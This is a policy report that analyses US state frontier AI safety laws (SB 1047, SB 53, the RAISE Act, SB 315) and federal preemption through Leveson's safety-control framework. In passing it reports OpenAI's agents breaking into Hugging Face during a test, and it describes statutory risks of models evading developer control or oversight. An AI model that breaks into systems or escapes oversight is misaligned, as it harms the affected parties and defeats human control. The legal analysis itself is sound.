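# US State Frontier AI Laws and Federal Preemption as Competing Controls on Developers

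## Controllers, control actions and preemption

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a handful of companies in the United States train them. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted safety laws for these companies. Whether a law covers a developer depends mainly on how much computing power it uses. A frontier developer is a company that trains a foundation model (a large model that can serve as the base for many products) using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws aim to prevent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

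The state laws rely mainly on the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals, and reports that all nine include a duty to write and publish such a document.

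Since 2025, parts of the federal government have tried to preempt state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law. Over the same period, federal officials have begun giving instructions to the same few frontier developers. A developer may therefore have to satisfy California and federal officials at once. Passing a law doesn't establish whether either group changes what the company does or only obtains a description of it. Engineers who study accidents have terms that help distinguish the two.

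### Safety as a control problem

The vocabulary comes from *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's book on why complex systems have accidents. Leveson treats safety as a property of whole systems. A valve's safety, for example, depends on the plant around it, so nobody can judge it by examining the valve alone. People keep a plant safe by imposing constraints on how its parts behave and interact, and an accident means that some constraint was not enforced. A safety control structure is the hierarchy of people, organizations and machines that enforces those constraints, with each level limiting what the level below may do.

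The basic unit of the structure is a loop in which a controller, a person or body, steers a process by issuing commands and watching the results. Its control actions are the commands, rules, penalties and permissions it uses to change what the controlled party does. Feedback is information about what the controlled party is doing and whether a control action worked. The controller also needs a model of the process's current state and how that state can change. A thermostat's model contains little more than the current temperature and the target. An official who oversees an AI company needs a much richer model, and most of the information for it has to come from the company.

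A controller's wrong model of the system can cause an accident even when every part works. John Thomas, an engineer who works with Leveson, gives the example of a planetary lander in *STPA Introduction* (2024). The lander's legs vibrated as they deployed, which produced a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air. The computer's model then showed the craft on the ground, so the computer disabled the thrusters and the lander crashed.

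Leveson's account of Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, bears more directly on law. Operators there commanded a valve to move, and their panel indicated that it had moved when it hadn't. The wiring detected whether power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved. Leveson states the general principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A regulator whose only evidence of a safety practice is a document about that practice is in much the same position as those operators.

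Influencing a controller is not the same as controlling it. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for analyzing hazards with these ideas, points out that a high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading doesn't control the controller. Control involves purpose, authority and supervision. It doesn't guarantee obedience. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, but pilots can still refuse an instruction that would endanger the flight. Reporting laws are hard to classify because a duty to report is a command to provide feedback.

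Control actions can also do harm. Leveson and Thomas identify four ways, and illustrate them with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

- The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires. The brakes stay off during landing.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. The brakes come on during takeoff, or come on too weakly during landing.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on too many seconds after touchdown.
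- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed enough to taxi.

Leveson and Thomas say the list is provably complete, and it applies fairly easily to statutes. A legislature can fail to act, or it can set a fine so small that a company treats it as a cost of business, much like braking too weakly. It can require a safety report that arrives after the model is on sale, or let a rule expire while the danger continues. Delay is a particular worry in a fast-moving industry because standards can take years to write, as Leveson notes.

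### When two controllers share one process

Giving two controllers power over the same process is sometimes good design. The handbook mentions several operators who can each abort an operation when they see danger, without first asking superiors for permission. But sharing control this way also has well-known hazards.

Two controllers can give conflicting instructions. In 2002, two aircraft converged over southern Germany. An automatic collision-avoidance system on board gave one set of instructions, and the air traffic controller on the ground gave another. One pilot followed the automatic system, the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. Leveson points out that either set of instructions would have prevented the collision if both pilots had followed it.

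Problems from overlap arise when each controller acts on an untested assumption about the other. During an approach to Bangalore, an A320 pilot switched off his flight director, a cockpit guidance system, and assumed that the copilot would do the same, but the copilot didn't. The aircraft entered the wrong descent mode, which contributed to its crash short of the runway.

A gap can also remain because each controller thinks the other has filled it. A typing error on a software tape caused the loss of a Titan rocket and the Milstar satellite it carried. Several groups had some responsibility for testing, but none ran the software with the actual tape because each assumed another group had.

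Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened where two groups worked on the same thing, though such areas accounted for little of the activity. The study covers one industry, and places where departments meet may be dangerous for other reasons, so the figure is weak evidence about other settings. The proposed mechanism is more useful. The more layers of management separate two groups from a common manager, the harder it is for them to communicate and the greater the risk. A state attorney general and the Commerce Department have no common manager. The nearest bodies with authority over both are Congress and the federal courts, which act slowly.

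### Four questions for a legal duty

Leveson lists four conditions for controlling anything. The controller needs a goal, an ability to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. The goal gives little trouble in this case, because the state laws name it. The remaining conditions suggest four questions to ask of any duty that a state places on a developer:

1. Authority: can the state issue the command?
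2. Constraint: must the developer change training, testing or release in response?
3. Feedback: does the state learn whether the developer did so?
4. Correction: can the state then put right what it finds?

The test adapts Leveson's concepts to statutes, but it is not her own. The questions about authority and constraint both come from her condition that a controller be able to affect the process. A lawful command can reach a company and still leave its models unchanged. The feedback question comes from her condition that a controller be able to observe the process. Correction completes the control loop, and it requires officials who understand the information they receive and have the power to act on it. A duty is a full control action only if the answer to all four questions is yes.

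Suppose a state passes a law, within its authority, that requires developers to publish a yearly description of their safety tests. The law would not constrain testing, because a company that runs no tests could comply by publishing a statement that it ran none. A law that barred developers from releasing a model until an outside laboratory had tested it and sent the state the results would constrain release and provide feedback. Whether it also allowed correction would depend on what officials could do about a bad result, such as stopping the release.

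Publication can change a company's conduct without compelling it, because customers, insurers, journalists and plaintiffs read what the company publishes. Leveson herself counts culture, insurance, the courts and self-interest among the social controls on safety. But in such cases somebody other than the state controls the company, using feedback that the state's law supplies, so these effects don't show that "must" is too demanding. Whether anyone takes on that role is a question of fact that can't be settled from the text of a statute.

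### Who can command a frontier developer

Leveson's general diagram of a regulated American industry has a box at the top for "Congress and Legislatures." Regulators, industry associations, insurers and courts come next, then company management, then the engineers. Laws, standards and penalties travel down through these levels, while accident reports, hearings, whistleblowers' complaints and lobbying travel up. For frontier AI, the top box has to be split because Congress and the state legislatures are separate controllers with different aims.

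Congress could impose duties on developers, displace state law or do both, but it has not yet passed a frontier AI statute. The White House acts through executive orders, which direct federal agencies. According to CSIS, an order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal money for states with "onerous" ones. The order targeted states, which are also controllers, rather than developers. Its reach is disputed, and the privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

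The Commerce Department administers export controls, which are commands. In June 2026 the federal government used them to block non-citizens' access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for national security risks. CAISI gets good feedback through agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but it has no power to command. The agreements are voluntary, and a White House order of June 2026 kept pre-release access voluntary.

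State legislatures write the duties, governors sign or veto them, and attorneys general enforce them. An attorney general can also force a company to provide feedback. In late September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In November Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A lawsuit of this kind is an attempt at correction, and a court decides whether it succeeds.

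Developers are at the bottom of this structure, but each one controls its own staff and models far more directly than any government does. Leveson thinks it much better for company management to take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in where companies are unwilling or unable. Developers also influence the commands they receive. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. It is therefore harder to conclude that these laws constrain developers, since a law that copies what companies already do may give them little to change.

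### Kinds of preemption

Federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and it can displace state law in three ways. One is express preemption, in which Congress writes the displacement into a statute. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would do this. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

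Conflict preemption does not require an express preemption clause. It applies when a court finds that a company cannot obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. If a federal statute required developers to keep certain test results secret and a state required them to publish the same results, the state requirement would be preempted. Field preemption applies when a court concludes that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state rules, even those that agree with the federal ones. Developers can learn from a well-drafted express clause which controller has lost its authority, but with conflict and field preemption, which are implied, they may have to wait for a court to decide.

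Preemption also varies in how much state law it displaces. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, so a state may still demand more, while a federal ceiling also displaces stronger ones.

Car emissions law shows how Congress can combine a federal ceiling with a federal floor. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, recount that California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s in response to Los Angeles smog. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case. Once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules, the industry asked for national standards. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution and allowed only California to seek a waiver. Federal standards became a ceiling for every other state and, when California held a waiver, something closer to a floor for California.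 Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could accept two standards but not more.

They also observe that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it displaces with a federal rule. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years, removing one controller, in Leveson's terms, without supplying another.

### Timeline, September 2024 to December 2026

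CSIS covers most of these events up to June 2026.

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes S.B. 1047, a frontier safety bill.
- July 2025: The Senate defeats the moratorium.
- September 2025: Newsom signs S.B. 53, a lighter frontier law.
- November 2025: Republican lawmakers try again to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
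- December 2025: President Trump issues the order against state AI laws, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- March 2026: The White House recommends a national AI law that would preempt state ones.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan's draft appears, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- By the end of June 2026: Illinois has approved S.B. 315, and federal export controls have hit two Anthropic models.
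- September to November 2026: California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI, then sues it.
- December 2026: Democrats prepare to take both chambers of Congress in January, which Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

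## SB 1047 and why California's governor vetoed it

S.B. 1047 went further than any other frontier AI bill that has reached a governor. The state Senate passed the final version of the bill, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, by 29 votes to 9 in August 2024, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a dangerous model, a prohibition missing from S.B. 53, which Newsom did sign.

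### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency would have reset both operation counts every year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

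The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

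Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety framework setting out its tests for critical harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had such frameworks, as Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Newsom, but some companies had none, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its own. The bill would have made companies' voluntary frameworks binding by requiring developers to implement them as written and put senior staff in charge of them. Developers would also have had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have demanded the full version.

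The bill would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant promptly stopping training and every copy of the model under their control. A company that runs a model in its own data centers can probably do most of this already, so the requirement would mainly have made it work out in advance under what conditions it would stop the model and what would happen to critical infrastructure that depended on it.

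The bill's strongest duty would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Before release, a developer had to test for that risk and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the tests showed an unreasonable risk, the developer would have had to add safeguards until the risk became reasonable, or keep the model off the market. The ban also covered internal use beyond training and evaluation, so a company couldn't withhold a model from customers but use it on its own software. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing anyone's permission, but the attorney general could have challenged their judgment in court. The quality of a developer's framework, and how it compared with those of similar developers, would have counted there as evidence of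 reasonable care.

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, show it unredacted records and publish a redacted version of its report. The auditor would have checked compliance with the law, and the developer could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. Still, the state would no longer have relied entirely on the company's own account of its conduct. A senior executive would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, giving that executive a reason to check that it was true.

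SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of safeguards, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The 72 hours would have started once the developer had grounds to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. Developers would therefore have needed monitoring good enough to notice incidents, and couldn't have waited to finish investigating before reporting them.

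SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and its means of payment, assess whether it planned to train such a model, and be able to cut off its access. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request, so the attorney general could have learned about a developer without relying on the developer.

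The bill capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For violations that caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general could still seek an injunction.

SB 1047 comes close to a full control action under the four-question test. The release ban would have constrained developers, the audits and incident reports would have provided feedback, and injunctions would have allowed correction. California's authority was less certain, and the bill provided that it would not apply where federal law preempted it.

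### Who supported it and who opposed it

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) thought the bill modest, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They argued that it created no licensing regime and relied on companies to assess their own risks. They dismissed the fear that companies would leave California, arguing that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered, and that no large company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over basic safety testing.

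Anthropic initially asked for amendments to SB 1047, and the legislature made many of them in August. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the changes removed criminal penalties for perjury, eliminated a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar "reasonable care." After these changes, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it wasn't certain, and it still worried that the attorney general might overreach by seeking injunctions before any harm had occurred.

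OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to a state, rather than the federal government, being in charge. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It also argued that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken everyone's efforts, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. It accepted state laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

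Other opponents objected to the bill's requirements. In a commentary for *Fortune*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, since programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might delete. In the final text, however, the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, which excluded copies that others had downloaded. Open-source developers had more reason to worry about the duty to take reasonable care over derivatives of their models, including some that other people had modified. A company that publishes its weights can't supervise what others do with them.

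Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed the bill on scientific grounds in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that AI safety was in its infancy and that the standardized tests developers would need to comply did not yet exist. She also thought the bill prioritized hypothetical catastrophes over existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She remained opposed after the August amendments. In a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that a model released openly in another state would still reach California through the internet. But they welcomed the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting requirements, both of which have counterparts in S.B. 53.

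### The veto message, argument by argument

Most of Newsom's (2024) veto message concerned which models the bill covered and what evidence supported it. He did not criticize the audits, the shutdown duty, the 72-hour reports or the fines.

The governor's best-known objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. This objection to the bill's aim has some force. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law.

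The danger of small models is a weak reason for a veto, though. The remedy is to cover them as well, since exempting the large ones protects nobody. Newsom also treated regulating by size and regulating by a system's "actual risks" as alternatives, but the bill did both. It required developers of models above a certain size to test them, and whether they could release a model depended on the risk they found. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

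His next complaint was also about which systems the bill targeted. He said it ignored whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This argument does not fit the harms in S.B. 1047 well, because a general-purpose chatbot that can help somebody build a biological weapon is dangerous even if nearly all its users ask it for recipes. It would be a good argument against a law on hiring software or medical diagnosis, where the danger depends on the use.

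Newsom's veto message mentioned the bill's strictness only briefly, in the phrase "stringent standards" and in a warning about curtailing innovation. He did not estimate the cost, and the evidence from others was thin. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, expected compliance to be feasible. Lofgren pointed out that Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe because of its rules, but that one decision doesn't establish that companies would have withheld models from California.

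Newsom also wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology, and the bill was more adaptable than he acknowledged. Developers would have written their own frameworks and reviewed them every year, and the agency could have updated its guidance and the compute thresholds. The main exception was the cost threshold, which was fixed.

Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of where their capabilities were heading. Wiener called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Lofgren had a point about immature tests, and a release ban is hard to apply when nobody agrees how to measure the risk. But the bill's tests, audits and incident reports would have produced some of the missing evidence,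 and Newsom himself wrote in the same veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. By his own account, then, he did not veto S.B. 1047 in order to leave the subject to the federal government.

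Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, which is roughly right. The governor's objections to what the bill covered pointed toward a law that reached more models or riskier uses. The law California eventually passed instead imposes lighter duties on much the same models.

### The California Report

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails," according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Li, who had opposed the bill in print the previous month; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio, who had supported the bill, was one of the outside reviewers of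 their draft.

The final version of the study Newsom had wanted appeared in June 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill and summed up its approach as "trust but verify." It found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed.

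Their recommendations nevertheless centered on information:

- **Publication.** Developers should disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of their models in use. An index of 14 major developers had given them an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 percent for openness about effects.
- **Outside evaluation.** Independent researchers should have legal protection when they test models, because companies' terms of service often forbid such work.
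- **Whistleblowers.** Protection might extend to employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own safety policy but no law.
- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report harmful events and users should be able to. The list of reportable events should start narrow, and agencies need the staff to read what arrives.
- **Thresholds.** Computing power should not decide coverage alone, but it can serve as a cheap first filter. States should be able to replace the measure as well as the number.

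The last item partly supports Newsom's complaint about size, although S.B. 1047 used something close to a first filter. The paper also urges caution about generic tests based on a company's characteristics, because small companies can build powerful models. The later state laws include such a test, a $500 million revenue threshold, but combine it with one based on computing power.

None of the report's eight key principles calls for a ban on releasing dangerous models or a requirement that developers be able to shut them down. That omission separates the report's approach from S.B. 1047 more than anything it argues against. New York and Illinois were already considering alternative bills built on published safety frameworks and yearly audits, but the report gave Newsom a basis for signing a transparency law. When he signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, his office's announcement included a statement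 from all three leaders of the group that wrote the report (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that disclosure often fails to produce accountability unless somebody verifies what companies disclose. Anthropic had gone further before the veto, telling Newsom that under transparency rules alone, a company could declare "very weak" safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

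## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

S.B. 53 partly addresses the concern Anthropic raised with Newsom. A developer may still declare weak safety practices, but once it publishes them, California can fine it for not following them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, S.B. 315, work the same way. Long passages of the three laws match almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a "core regulatory template."

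California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). MeriTalk reports that the Illinois governor's office gives the same date for that state's law, but the statute delays the safety framework and audit requirements until 2028. Only California's requirements are therefore binding in 2026.

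### How bargaining changed the texts

Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored S.B. 53, according to a Senate analysis by the California Legislature (2025). In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire outside auditors, but they removed it before passage. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

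New York's bill changed more, and much of the change came after the governor signed it. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) says Governor Hochul has altered about one bill in seven this way. It also says that legislators are not legally required to make the agreed changes, but that none have tested what happens if they don't. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing on changes with legislative leaders, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

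The amendment repealed and replaced the December text. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) explains that Hochul and the legislators had agreed on three of the changes when she signed: a $500 million revenue test would replace a test based on the cost of computing, penalties would fall, and the Department of Financial Services would get an oversight office. The amended text also requires a framework and a transparency report instead of a "safety and security protocol", as the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reports. Most of these changes brought New York's law closer to California's, but California has no such office or register of developers.

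Illinois kept the audit requirement in S.B. 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling (Daily Herald, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*). Related bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

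| | California (S.B. 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (S.B. 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Transparency report | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release, with machine-readable summaries |
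| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
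| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

### Which companies and which risks

All three laws use the 10^26 threshold and count computing power from both the original training run and later training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model of that size, before it has anything to release. The wording is less clear about a company that lightly modifies another developer's frontier model, because it can be read as counting the original developer's computing power toward the modifier's total. S.B. 1047 addressed this case with a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

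Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold need only publish a basic report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, they also must not retaliate against whistleblowers. The requirements for a framework, summaries of internal-use risk, registration and an audit apply only to large frontier developers.

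All three states also list the same kinds of catastrophic risk: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; and a model evading the control of its developer or user. A billion-dollar cyberattack seems to fall outside the list if a criminal directs the model through it step by step, because a human is then supervising the model closely.

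The definition also excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a condition that excludes few chatbots offered on the internet. It exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities, along with Empire AI, a consortium set up under state law. California's law has no such exemptions. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt these updates, whereas S.B. 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing thresholds.

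California and Illinois also preempt local regulation. California's S.B. 53 overrides local rules adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### Registration

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the cost of administering the law. In form, this is the strictest rule in any of the three laws, because it bars developers that haven't met these conditions from training models as well as releasing them.

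The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires the statement to identify the company, its addresses, its owners and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half. Illinois requires the same information. The office can require further information on the form, but neither statute authorizes officials to reject a developer because its model is dangerous.

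The fine for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid assessment and any other penalty that applies. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Officials learn from the registrations whom they are regulating and whom to contact, which California's officials have to find out on their own. New York and Illinois must also publish the list of developers who have filed.

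### Writing a framework and following it

The central duty of a large frontier developer under California's S.B. 53 is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted from the bill text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York and Illinois laws state this duty with the same four verbs.

The framework has to cover ten subjects:

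- how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when a model might
- how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- when and how it updates the framework
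- the security of unreleased model weights
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- the internal governance that ensures all this happens
- risks from its own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight

California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference might help New York's attorney general argue that a vague framework doesn't comply with the law. But none of the three laws sets a minimum standard for the practices themselves. They don't set a capability threshold, specify a safeguard or require a developer to hold back a model that fails its tests.

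The duty to comply therefore constrains a developer only as much as the framework it writes and publishes. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place, releasing the model without them would break state law. If the company says only that it will take such a finding into account, it is hard to see how it could violate the framework.

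A developer may change its own framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the three laws requires notice before the change takes effect, so a company that expects to miss a commitment can weaken it first and explain afterwards. The company would face pressure from readers, since loosening a rule a week before a release would be awkward to justify, but the state has no power to reject the change.

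The ban on false statements backs up the duty to comply. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The ban isn't limited to documents that the laws require, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews as well. It exempts a statement only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

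These two rules bar a company from publishing an impressive policy and ignoring it. A company that skipped a promised test would violate the duty to comply, and would commit a separate violation if it claimed to have run the test. But a company can still easily get around the law by promising very little. The California legislature seems to have relied on the major developers having already written frameworks. In its findings, the legislature described publishing them as an industry best practice, and complained mainly that not every company's reporting was consistent and sufficient.

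### Transparency reports and internal use

When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report need only include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that AI companies already tend to publish with a new model.

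Illinois requires machine-readable summaries of the assessments a company makes under its framework, so that the company's claims are easier to verify. The law's section on transparency reports has no start date of its own, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. This gap probably won't matter much, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

A developer may publish the report at the same time as it releases the model. State officials don't see the report beforehand and there is no waiting period, so it gives them feedback on a decision the company has already made. If the reporting duty were meant to stop a dangerous release, Leveson and Thomas would call it a command that comes too late. Having to publish results on release day may still lead a developer to test more carefully beforehand, but the laws leave that to the developer.

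Developers can redact what they publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statutes don't create a procedure for officials to challenge a redaction.

A company that uses a model only for its own work has not "deployed" it and does not have to issue a transparency report. This could leave out some of the most capable systems, since a laboratory may use a model for research long before it sells access. To cover such use, the laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while in New York and Illinois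 the state must agree to it.

These summaries stay confidential. Because the requirement covers "any" assessments, a developer reports only those it has made, and its framework determines how often it makes them. S.B. 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would have applied directly to internal use.

### Critical safety incidents

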